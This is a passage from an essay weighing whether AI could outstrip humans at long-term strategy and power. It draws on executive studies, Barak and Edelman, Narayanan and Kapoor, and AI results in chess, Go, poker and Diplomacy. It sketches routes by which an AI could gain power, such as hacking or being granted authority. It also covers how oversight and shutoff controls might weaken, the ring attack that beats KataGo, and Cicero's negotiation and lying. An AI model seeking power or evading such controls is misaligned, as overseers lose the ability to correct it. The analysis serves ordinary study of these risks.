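| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
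| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of the largest companies, who earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers, and they don't.

But the same table also shows an opposite trend among chief executives, whose scores rise with the size of the company even though the head of a larger company probably plans further ahead and for more people. The gap between doctors and executives may also have more to do with selection than with the work. Medical schools choose students largely by their exam results, while boards and voters also look for other things. AI Impacts notes that if executives also need charisma, and few people have both great charisma and great intelligence, the average executive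 will score below the average doctor even if every extra point of intelligence helps.

A larger study of Swedish executives supports this explanation. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) found that chief executives differed from other skilled professionals most in noncognitive ability, which the army assessed by interview. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, according to Business Insider's *An uncomfortable view on what really makes a CEO successful*. Adams and colleagues put the same executive in the top 5% for cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height combined. Pay rose almost linearly with these traits, with no sign of diminishing returns. However, an earlier version of the study (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2014) attributed less than a quarter of executives' extra pay to the traits, which leaves plenty of room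 for experience and luck. Knüpfer and colleagues suggested to Science Norway that many of the cleverest people may not want the job.

These figures describe who gets a job, not how well a more intelligent person would do it, and they cover only the human range of ability. The scores are decent evidence that leadership isn't mainly a matter of raw intelligence, but they can't show how much an AI would gain from being far beyond that range.

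Barak and Edelman see little evidence that talent for leadership carries over from one setting to another the way talent for chess or mathematics does. Steve Jobs was extremely successful at Apple and much less so at NeXT, another computer company. An AI that had learned to run one company well might have the same difficulty with the next. But many copies of it could run different companies and pool what they learned.

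### The AI adviser, the AI chief executive and the right opponent

Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and recommends one, but people decide. The adviser has to explain how its recommendation would improve something they can measure, such as the market share gained by selling a product at a loss. An AI chief executive chooses a whole strategy, which may make no measurable progress for years and may have no short explanation. The owners would have to follow it blindly to the end, since stopping halfway would lose the benefit.

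Barak and Edelman think AI advisers could plausibly be useful, but see little or no evidence for the kind of strategy that only an AI chief executive could pursue. They also doubt that boards, which already argue about how good their human executives are, would trust an AI so completely. They can't rule out a middle case, in which an AI has superhuman intuition and makes decisions that work but that it can't explain, but they saw no sign of this in the AI of 2022.

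But an AI chief executive could be better than a human one without a mysterious strategy. The head of a large company has time to read only a few summaries of its activities, whereas an AI could read every sales record and customer complaint. Some knowledge within a company is never recorded, a problem the economist Friedrich Hayek described for whole economies, but the AI would still begin with far more information than a human.

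Barak and Edelman's most important point is that people in a struggle for money or power would use AI too. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Both use AI for short-term work, so neither has an advantage there. The companies differ only in who sets the long-term strategy, the task at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to gain least.

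Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer added anything. If strategy outside games is like chess in this respect, people with AI advisers will end up approving whatever the advisers propose, and a company with a human chief executive will mainly be slower than one run by an AI.

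One commenter on LessWrong asked how easily a human with an AI adviser turns into an AI with a human attached. Another replied that a human-led team would have a real advantage because others would consider it less dangerous and be more willing to cooperate with it. That advantage could be large in coalition politics, where a leader needs allies, and small in share trading, where traders don't know who is on the other side of a deal. A third noted that human-led teams also depend on tools that do what their users want, which chatbots at the time did not do reliably.

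A different objection is that an AI could win without any advantage in long-term strategy. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay observed that an AI needs to be much better than people at only one kind of plan, so Barak and Edelman have to show that no such kind exists. A commenter on LessWrong said that an AI with no edge in long, complicated plans will choose short, simple ones that use the edge it has, such as breaking into as many computers as possible.

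Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass today's humans at hacking, but they argue that defenders will have AI too, and could use it to write much more software with a mathematical proof that it works as specified. They may be right, but then the dispute is about whether defenders can keep up with attackers, which has little to do with how unpredictable the distant future is. AI might do great damage through short-term actions such as hacking even if it never surpasses humans at long-term strategy.

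### Learning from distant rewards

Barak and Edelman also doubt that developers could train an AI to be good at long-term strategy. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts according to the rewards it receives. If the reward comes only at the end, the system learns almost nothing from an attempt in which it makes an irreversible mistake. If the chance of such a mistake at each step is p, the share of attempts that survive H steps is (1 − p)^H. For p = 5% and H = 100, this is about 0.6%, so the system would need about 170 attempts on average to reach the end once.

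AlphaZero avoided the problem because a chess program, unlike a company, can return to an earlier position and try a different move. If each attempt at a business strategy took ten years, 170 attempts in a row would take 1,700 years.

The calculation is correct, but it depends heavily on the 5% figure. A system that hits a dead end in only 0.5% of its steps survives 100 of them in about 61% of attempts. LLMs start with an advantage because their training on text has taught them which steps usually make sense. Many mistakes are also reversible. For instance, an agent that notices a bug in its own program can fix it and continue. Developers can also reward progress along the way, such as by counting how many tests the unfinished program passes.

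The performance of AI agents in 2025 and 2026 suggests that the number of steps is a smaller obstacle than Barak and Edelman feared, provided that success is easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report rapid progress on such tasks but see a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. A research paper takes weeks or months to write, and experts can judge it soon afterwards. A ten-year strategy both takes longer and is harder to judge.

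The risk of harm also slows practice in the real world. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data, which improved performance further. AlphaZero's loop took a few hours, while the cars' took over two decades because the companies couldn't put unsafe cars on the road to gather data. Societies are also unlikely to let an AI run thousands of experiments on economic policy. An AI could practise politics in simulations, but real voters and ministers may behave differently from simulated ones.

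### Power and irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor think the whole debate relies too much on the idea of intelligence and should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They attribute humanity's growing power to its knowledge and tools, not to better brains. Because they regard AI as another such tool, they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

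*AI as Normal Technology* accepts that chess is an exception but expects few important tasks to be like it. People calculate so slowly that a human paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. Where speed is essential in other work, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest. Narayanan's slides of the same title use chess as an example of a task limited by computation, whereas medical research is limited by knowledge, and even a faster thinker has to wait for the results of a clinical trial.

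Intelligence is different from power, but a capable AI could use one to gain the other. It could earn money or break into computers, and governments or companies might give it authority because it made good decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing. They want to stop those capabilities from turning into power by restricting what AI systems can access, monitoring them and building in automatic shutoffs.

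Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that having a person approve every decision rarely works well, because the person starts approving everything without proper checks or the organisation loses to a less careful competitor. They hope that lighter forms of oversight will avoid both outcomes, and that regulation will restrain careless companies. But no regulator has authority over rival states, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. Their case is therefore weakest for war, where a commander who stops to check the AI's advice may lose to one who doesn't.

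Their other argument is that in many fields people already perform close to the limit set by irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no forecaster can remove. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, a government has a 70% chance of surviving the year. A perfect forecaster says 70%. A common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting survival as 1 and collapse as 0. The perfect forecaster's average error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecaster who says 60% has an average error of 0.22. Nearly all of that 0.22 is irreducible, so even a superintelligence could improve the score by only 0.01.

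Small improvements in a forecasting score can still be worth a lot. If a betting market charges 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar when the government survives, someone who knows the true chance is 70% makes an average profit of 17% on each ticket. Over hundreds of such bets, that person would almost certainly become richer than the other bettors, so forecasting close to the limit of what can be predicted protects people only when the contests are few.

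Narayanan and Kapoor derive two predictions from this view of human ability. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Forecasting tournaments and persuasion experiments can test these predictions.

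Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a well-known set of persuasion tests because the subjects had nothing to lose, or at most gave up a £20 bonus to charity, as people often do voluntarily. Success in such tests doesn't show that an AI could talk an official into betraying a government. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about persuasion, remarking that superior intelligence is of limited help in getting a dog to give up a bone. A commenter on LessWrong answered that a human is still much better at this than another dog, because a human can distract the dog or offer it something it likes more. Likewise, an AI that can offer people something they want may not need to persuade them to act against their interests.

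People could disagree about what "meaningfully" means in both predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience when persuading others. But impatience may not be minor, since a human negotiator might give up after a few hours, while an AI could hold a thousand conversations at once and keep them all going for a year.

By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues, writing with Rishi Bommasani, were calling advanced AI transformative and expecting its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They argue that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, and that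 institutions need serious reform to cope. They consider society's ability to withstand harm from AI the most neglected defence, and want it greatly strengthened.

Slow institutions would hold back an AI that had to work through them, for example by winning elections or getting a new drug approved, but they would help an AI that was working against them. If a ministry needs two years to replace its vulnerable software, an attacker has two years to exploit it, and a faster AI can do more in that time.

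## How AI came to beat humans at two-sided games, and where it still loses

Both sides of the dispute accept that AI beats people at chess and Go. It learned to do so through training that relies on conditions found in games but mostly absent from politics.

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recounts that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo began by studying human games, but its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned only by playing against themselves.

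### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how AlphaZero combines a neural network, search and self-play.

Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, v, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). These outputs are useless until the network has been trained.

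The search improves on the network's first impression by trying out possible continuations, 800 of them for each move during training. Each try starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined before. The network estimates the result there, and the program updates the average value of every move along the line. At each step, the search picks the move a in position s with the highest value of

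Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result so far of the lines that include this move, and P(s,a) is the network's probability for it. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The search favours moves that have turned out well, but adds a bonus for moves that it has rarely tried and to which the network gives a high probability.

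Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has had 80 of them, with an average result of 0.20 and a network probability of 60%. It scores 0.20 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.27. Move B has had only 4 tries, with an average of 0.05 and a probability of 20%. It scores 0.05 + 0.2 × 10/5, or 0.45, so B gets the next try. If B keeps returning 0.05, its bonus shrinks with each try and the search soon goes back to A. In a match, the program plays whichever move it has tried most often.

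Self-play turns these searches into training data. The search usually chooses better than the network would alone, so the program adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the actual result of the game, π(a) is the share of the search's tries that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. (A minor extra term keeps the network's parameters small.) The first part shrinks as the network predicts results better, the second as its probabilities approach the search's choices. A better network then makes the next search better, which gives the network something better to imitate.

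DeepMind trained AlphaZero on 44 million chess games, which it generated in nine hours using 5,000 specialised chips. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, and the finished version won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against it, a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it won by making better choices about which positions to examine.

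The same method also beat the leading programs at Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls it surprising that one design can play all three. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go. AlphaZero also had the exact rules of each game, which it used to work out the position after each move it considered.

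### Why an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average

Hidden information changes how to play a game well. If a poker player bets only with strong hands, opponents soon learn to fold, so a good strategy has to bluff at random some of the time. Researchers can use game theory to prove how well such a strategy will do.

Two strategies form an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has one. If the first player wins an amount V on average when both play the equilibrium, then the first player's equilibrium strategy wins at least V on average against any opponent. The second player can't do better by switching to another strategy, and whatever the second player loses by switching, the first player gains. If the players take turns going first, any advantage from going first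 cancels out, and someone who plays the equilibrium can't lose on average.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. Someone who does this breaks even against a beginner, a champion or an opponent who has read the strategy in advance. But they also only break even against someone who always plays rock. Equilibrium players do better in poker, because many common mistakes, such as folding strong hands, lose chips against almost any opponent.

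The guarantee holds only on average, so an equilibrium player can still lose a particular hand. It also requires two players with exactly opposite interests, which excludes six-player poker, the board game Diplomacy and nearly everything a foreign ministry does.

### Poker and the arithmetic of regret

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals in January 2017 and won about $1.8 million in chips. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus used "overbets", bets much larger than the pot, which top players did not use at the time.

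Libratus approached the equilibrium through regret minimisation. In this method, a program plays against itself repeatedly. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better it would have done by always taking that action. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

Suppose a player facing a bet starts by folding, calling and raising a third of the time each. The program calculates that from this point folding is worth 0 chips, calling 4 and raising 5, so the current mixture is worth (0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3. The regret for each action is its value minus 3, which is −3 for folding, +1 for calling and +2 for raising. The program ignores the negative total and chooses the other actions in proportion to theirs, so next time it calls a third of the time, raises two-thirds of the time and never folds.

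The opponent is learning too. If it adapts so that raising now loses 3 chips while calling gains 3, the new mixture is worth −1, and the new regrets are +1 for folding, +4 for calling and −2 for raising. The totals become −2, 5 and 0, so the program switches to calling every time. The latest mixture may keep swinging like this, but in a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero.

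Full poker has too many situations for this procedure, so Libratus ran it on a simplified version that grouped similar hands and bets. During a real hand, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy for the part of the game it had reached.

### Stratego, StarCraft II and Dota 2

Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. Its tree of possible games is about 10^175 times larger than Go's, too large for the kind of search that worked in Go and poker. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which learned through self-play to approximate an equilibrium without search or a model of its opponent. It won 84% of 50 games against experts on the Gravon website and reached the site's all-time top three. DeepNash plays at an expert level, but it doesn't dominate humans as chess programs do.

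Results in video games are harder to interpret because reflexes and eyesight matter. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals by a combined ten games to nil, helped by its speed, its precision and its wider view of the map. A month later, a version with a restricted view lost to one of them, Grzegorz Komincz. That version had trained for only a week, so its loss doesn't prove that the wider view explained the earlier wins. A later version, with a restricted view and limits on how fast it could act, ranked above 99.8% of active players. DeepMind never showed that AlphaStar could reliably beat the best players under those limits.

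*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a team of five AI players. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of about 7,000 games against the public. It reacted in about a fifth of a second, close to human speed, but it had an advantage in perception because it received the state of the game directly as data instead of reading it from a screen. The matches also allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. The wins are still good evidence of coordination and planning within this reduced game.

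Such training now takes much less computing power. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the best player of an online strategy game in which each side sees only part of the map. Training it took only seven days on four graphics processors. It clearly beat the two strongest humans, 189–67 and 32–18, but they still won about a quarter and just over a third of their games against it. Programs called "superhuman" can have very different leads over people. By the Elo formula, this one led by about 180 points over one player and 100 over the other, compared with roughly 700 for Stockfish over Carlsen.

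### What the training needed

All these systems could start a new game whenever they liked, at no cost beyond electricity. The table lists what else they had.

| System | Simulator | Score | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | Exact rules | Win, draw or loss | 44 million games |
| Libratus | Exact rules | Chips won | Millions of processor-hours |
| DeepNash | Exact rules | Win or loss | Billions of games |
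| AlphaStar | The game itself | Win or loss | Up to 200 years of play for each version |
| OpenAI Five | The game itself | Win or loss, plus points for progress such as gold | About 45,000 years of play |

A market provides a clear score, and a firm that trades every few seconds gets plenty of attempts, but it has no exact simulator and no free restart after a bankruptcy. War as a whole offers none of these four things, although some parts of it do. Missiles obey known physics, so a developer can simulate a million interceptions and count the hits. AI is therefore likely to become superhuman at parts of warfare well before it becomes superhuman at deciding which wars to fight.

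Developers might try to get round the shortage by having AI invent its own practice problems. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) examines this approach in programming, where one AI, the challenger, sets tasks for another, the solver. The challenger gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds only occasionally. The paper shows that a sufficiently intelligent challenger can get that reward by setting tasks that teach the solver nothing useful, at which point progress stops. In chess, an AI can keep beating copies of itself only by playing better chess, but an AI that practised diplomacy in crises of its own invention could get better at winning them while learning little about real governments. The paper's proposed remedies include tying the tasks closely to real material and limiting self-play.

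### The Go program that loses to bad players

KataGo, a free Go program that trains much as AlphaZero did, is so strong that people no longer play it on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported that Shin had five hours to think in the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

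Yet much weaker players can beat KataGo without a head start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could check how the copy's network would respond to any position. Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, and a simple extra rule stopped it completely. They then trained a second attacker against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

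The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. A human would see the danger and defend. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until one move before.

The attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise a terrible player. Amateurs beat it easily, although they lose to KataGo, so no single rating can describe these results. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the trick without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would normally make it almost impossible for KataGo to lose.

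This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because KataGo doesn't play an equilibrium strategy. An idealised form of self-play would converge to one, but Go has around 10^172 possible positions, and training visits a tiny fraction of them. KataGo also trained against itself, so its opponent misjudged rings too and never punished the mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods that worked in poker and Stratego, or training against a varied population of opponents, may produce programs that are harder to exploit.

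Attempts to fix KataGo have only partly succeeded. Its developers started a small share of its practice games from ring positions, and the original attack stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers. One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, though *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports a win rate of only 27% when it searched 65,536. Another beat the stronger May 2024 version in 56% of games even at 65,536. The researchers also found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

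Tseng and colleagues tried two further defences. They trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at the higher setting. They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, called a vision transformer, and it lost 78% of games to a ring attack. That makes the original network design an unlikely cause of the weakness and self-play a more likely one. Defending against any particular attack took few resources, but each defence failed against variants that look nearly the same to a person.

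KataGo itself moved to transformer networks in August 2026, and its training site describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. It isn't known whether ring attacks still beat them, but they may, since the earlier transformer failed against such attacks. The same month, Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go AI by "playing dumb", even after giving it a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke showed no games against the new networks, so his remark doesn't establish whether they can be beaten this way.

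The attacks show that a program can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that a child could learn to exploit. Tseng and colleagues expect this problem to be worse outside games. Go allows a few hundred moves at most and has only one way to win, whereas an enemy in a war has many more ways to do something strange.

But the attackers had advantages a government would rarely have. They had a copy of their opponent, which never changed, and could play against it as often as they liked in a perfect simulator. A state at war can't fight practice wars against its enemy's AI unless it has stolen or bought the same system. The lack of a simulator makes it hard both to train a superhuman strategist and to find its blind spots. AI systems that anyone can rent are more exposed. Once people understood the ring attack, they used it to beat several other Go programs that the attacking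 program had never trained against, so an attack that beats one AI may also work on similar ones.

### When human partners stopped helping

If AI has blind spots that people don't share, a human and an AI should be stronger together than either alone. In chess this was true for a while. In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a chess program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Their main skill was knowing which program to trust in which kind of position.

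Humans probably stopped adding anything to a program's play in ordinary chess games during the 2010s, more than a decade after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though the date is uncertain. In a 2014 online tournament, teams with a human reportedly still won more games than programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman noted that there seem to have been no major tournaments of this kind since AlphaZero appeared in 2017. If strategy outside games follows the same course, human planners will remain useful for some years after AI first beats them, but not indefinitely.

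A human partner makes a difference only by overruling the program. If a good intervention helps as much as a bad one hurts, the human has to be right in more than half of the disagreements to improve on the program's results. A grandmaster who disagrees with a program rated 700 points higher will usually be wrong, and has no information that the program lacks. A foreign minister might have such information, for example from a private conversation revealing that the other side's leader is about to resign. Overruling the AI could then be the right choice even if the AI reasons much better. This advantage will shrink as governments give their AI systems access to more of what ministers know.

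A human partner can also cover for an AI's blind spots. In a game against the ring attacker, an amateur who knew the trick could rescue KataGo by overruling it once or twice, and even novices can easily learn the defence. But KataGo had been public for about three years before Wang and colleagues exposed the weakness, and they knew of nobody who had exploited it in that time. A partner who felt uneasy about a ring in 2021 would have seen KataGo's estimate of a 99% chance of winning, and would probably have let it play on.

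## Games with several players and bargaining

In a trade dispute or a war with many participants, two of them can often gain by helping each other at the expense of a third. Chess, Go and two-player poker leave no room for such alliances. Six-player poker leaves a little and the board game Diplomacy leaves a lot, so they are better tests of whether AI's skill would carry over to politics. But in these games an equilibrium strategy can lose, even on average.

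### Why the guarantee needs two players

An opponent's mistake can hurt you in a game with three players, though not in a game between two players with opposite interests. Suppose three countries are equally strong and none can gain by attacking. If one attacks another anyway, both lose soldiers, and the third can take land from each. The country under attack was playing its part of an equilibrium and still lost. Two countries can also agree to divide the third between them, and the third may be unable to stop them alone.

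Many of these games also have several equilibria, and the players have to end up in the same one. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Libratus, illustrate this with a game in which each player puts a lemonade stand on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Spacing the stands evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it. If each player works out a different one, the stands will probably end up unevenly spaced, although nobody has miscalculated. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

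A small bargaining game shows how this affects self-play. Two allies must each decide, without talking, whether to attack in the north or the south. They succeed only if they choose the same place, and success in the north is worth more.

| | Partner attacks north | Partner attacks south |
|---|---|---|
| **You attack north** | 4 points each | 0 each |
| **You attack south** | 0 each | 3 points each |

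Attacking north together and attacking south together are both equilibria. If a program and its copy start with random moves, attacking north earns each of them 4 × 0.5 = 2 points on average and attacking south only 1.5, so both start choosing north more often. This raises the average score for attacking north further, and soon both always attack north and get 4 points each.

Suppose that people always attack south, perhaps because an old handbook recommended it. The program attacks north, so it gets nothing with a human partner, while a beginner who copies other people gets 3 points. More self-play won't help, because the program already plays perfectly with its copy. If a share q of people attack north, attacking north earns 4q points on average and attacking south earns 3(1 − q), so north is the better choice only if q is above 3/7, about 43%.

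People would solve this problem by talking, but language is itself a convention. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that programs that learned to communicate through self-play alone would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### Six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, learned six-player poker by playing against itself, without any human games. It used a form of Libratus's regret method, which is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players. Brown and Sandholm did not aim for one and judged the program by whether it beat professionals.

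One copy of the poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. It won an average of 4.8 chips per hand after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 2.5. The big blind, a compulsory opening bet, was 100 chips. Professionals consider Pluribus's win rate high. Training took eight days on one server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

Two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost 3.2 chips per hand on average. Facebook AI (2019) later reported a result for Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker. He lost 0.5 chips per hand with a standard error of 1.0, so the match doesn't show whether he or Pluribus was better.

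Pluribus beat experts at poker with several players, although no theory guaranteed that its strategy would succeed. But poker is an easier case because players have few opportunities to communicate or collude, and they don't need partners, so a program can't fail by misjudging what a partner will do. Facebook AI itself warned that the approach might not work in every setting with several players, and that existing self-play methods fail even in some very simple coordination games.

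### Diplomacy without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe just before the First World War. There are 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. Each turn, players negotiate in private, then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can support another unit's move, including another player's. Since units of equal strength block each other, players need allies to advance, but allies can break their promises. If a game ends in a draw, a common rule scores each player by squaring their number of supply centres and dividing by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%.

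Researchers began with a version of Diplomacy that allows no messages between players. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play alone. In a two-player version with only France and Austria, DORA beat top human players, scoring 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

In the full game, the same method produced a program, DORA, that played well only with copies of itself. A lone copy of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, scored just 1.1% against six DORAs. But a lone DORA among six SearchBots scored 11%, less than an equal share. The researchers then trained a second DORA in the same way, changing only the random numbers, and put one of each version among six of the other. The lone DORAs scored about 3% and 8%. Each version had apparently settled on its own conventions, which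 the other didn't share. Being too clever for players with human habits wouldn't explain DORA's trouble, since it did no better among equally strong programs.

The same group, at Facebook's parent company Meta, then found a way to keep self-play close to human conventions. Their next program, Diplodocus, gives up some expected score to stay near human play. In its simplest form, it chooses a move a with a probability proportional to

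h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where h(a) is how often people would choose the move in that position, Q(a) is the score the program expects from it, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. A very large λ copies people, mistakes included. A very small λ goes only by the score.

In the north-south game, suppose 10% of people attack north and 90% south. With a partner who follows this pattern, attacking north is worth an average of 0.4 points and attacking south 2.7. If λ is 1, north gets a weight of 0.1 × e^0.4, or about 0.15, and south 0.9 × e^2.7, or about 13.4. The program therefore attacks south 99% of the time, compared with 90% for people, so planning has strengthened the human convention instead of replacing it. Diplodocus also models other players as sticking to human habits to varying degrees, while keeping its own λ low, so it predicts human-like moves but plays better ones.

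In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one program and six humans, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. Another program, DORA, came 32nd with 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing who had played them, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to work with.

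### Cicero and the value of talk

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, added conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) describes how the researchers joined a small language model to a planner of this anchored kind. They had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages. There were nearly 13 million messages in all.

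Cicero first predicts what each player will do, based on the board and its conversations with them. The predictions start from how people have behaved in similar positions, and the planner then shifts them towards moves that would benefit the player making them. This gives Cicero some protection against lies, because it gives less weight to a promise that the other player would gain by breaking. Cicero then chooses its own best orders and, for each conversation, a move that would help Cicero and that the other player might plausibly accept. The language model writes a message consistent with those orders and that move, and a series of filters removes messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much.

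Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Among the 19 players with at least five games, it came second. The opponents didn't know they were playing a program, and only one mentioned a suspicion afterwards.

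Cicero's score is the best evidence so far that AI can do well against people in a game of shifting alliances, but it doesn't show whether Cicero won by negotiating well or by moving its armies well.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They ran 24 games in which two to four humans played and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it had been only as good as the humans. It also usually held more territory than humans playing the same country.

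Cicero's messages were less impressive. The researchers asked players to enter their planned orders before negotiations began, so they could see when a suggestion changed someone's mind. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, but Cicero succeeded in only 10.9%. In a separate set of games among seven Ciceros, only three could send messages. Sending messages about concrete moves gained them only about 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages, a difference within the margin of error, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more.

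Cicero may be more persuasive than the figures suggest, because players knew they faced a machine and had mostly worked out which player it was by the end of the game. They suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, twice the rate for human messages. Yet Cicero broke its commitments to humans about half as often as humans broke theirs to one another, by the researchers' rather imprecise automatic count. If officials were as suspicious of an AI negotiator, it could lose much of the benefit of being honest.

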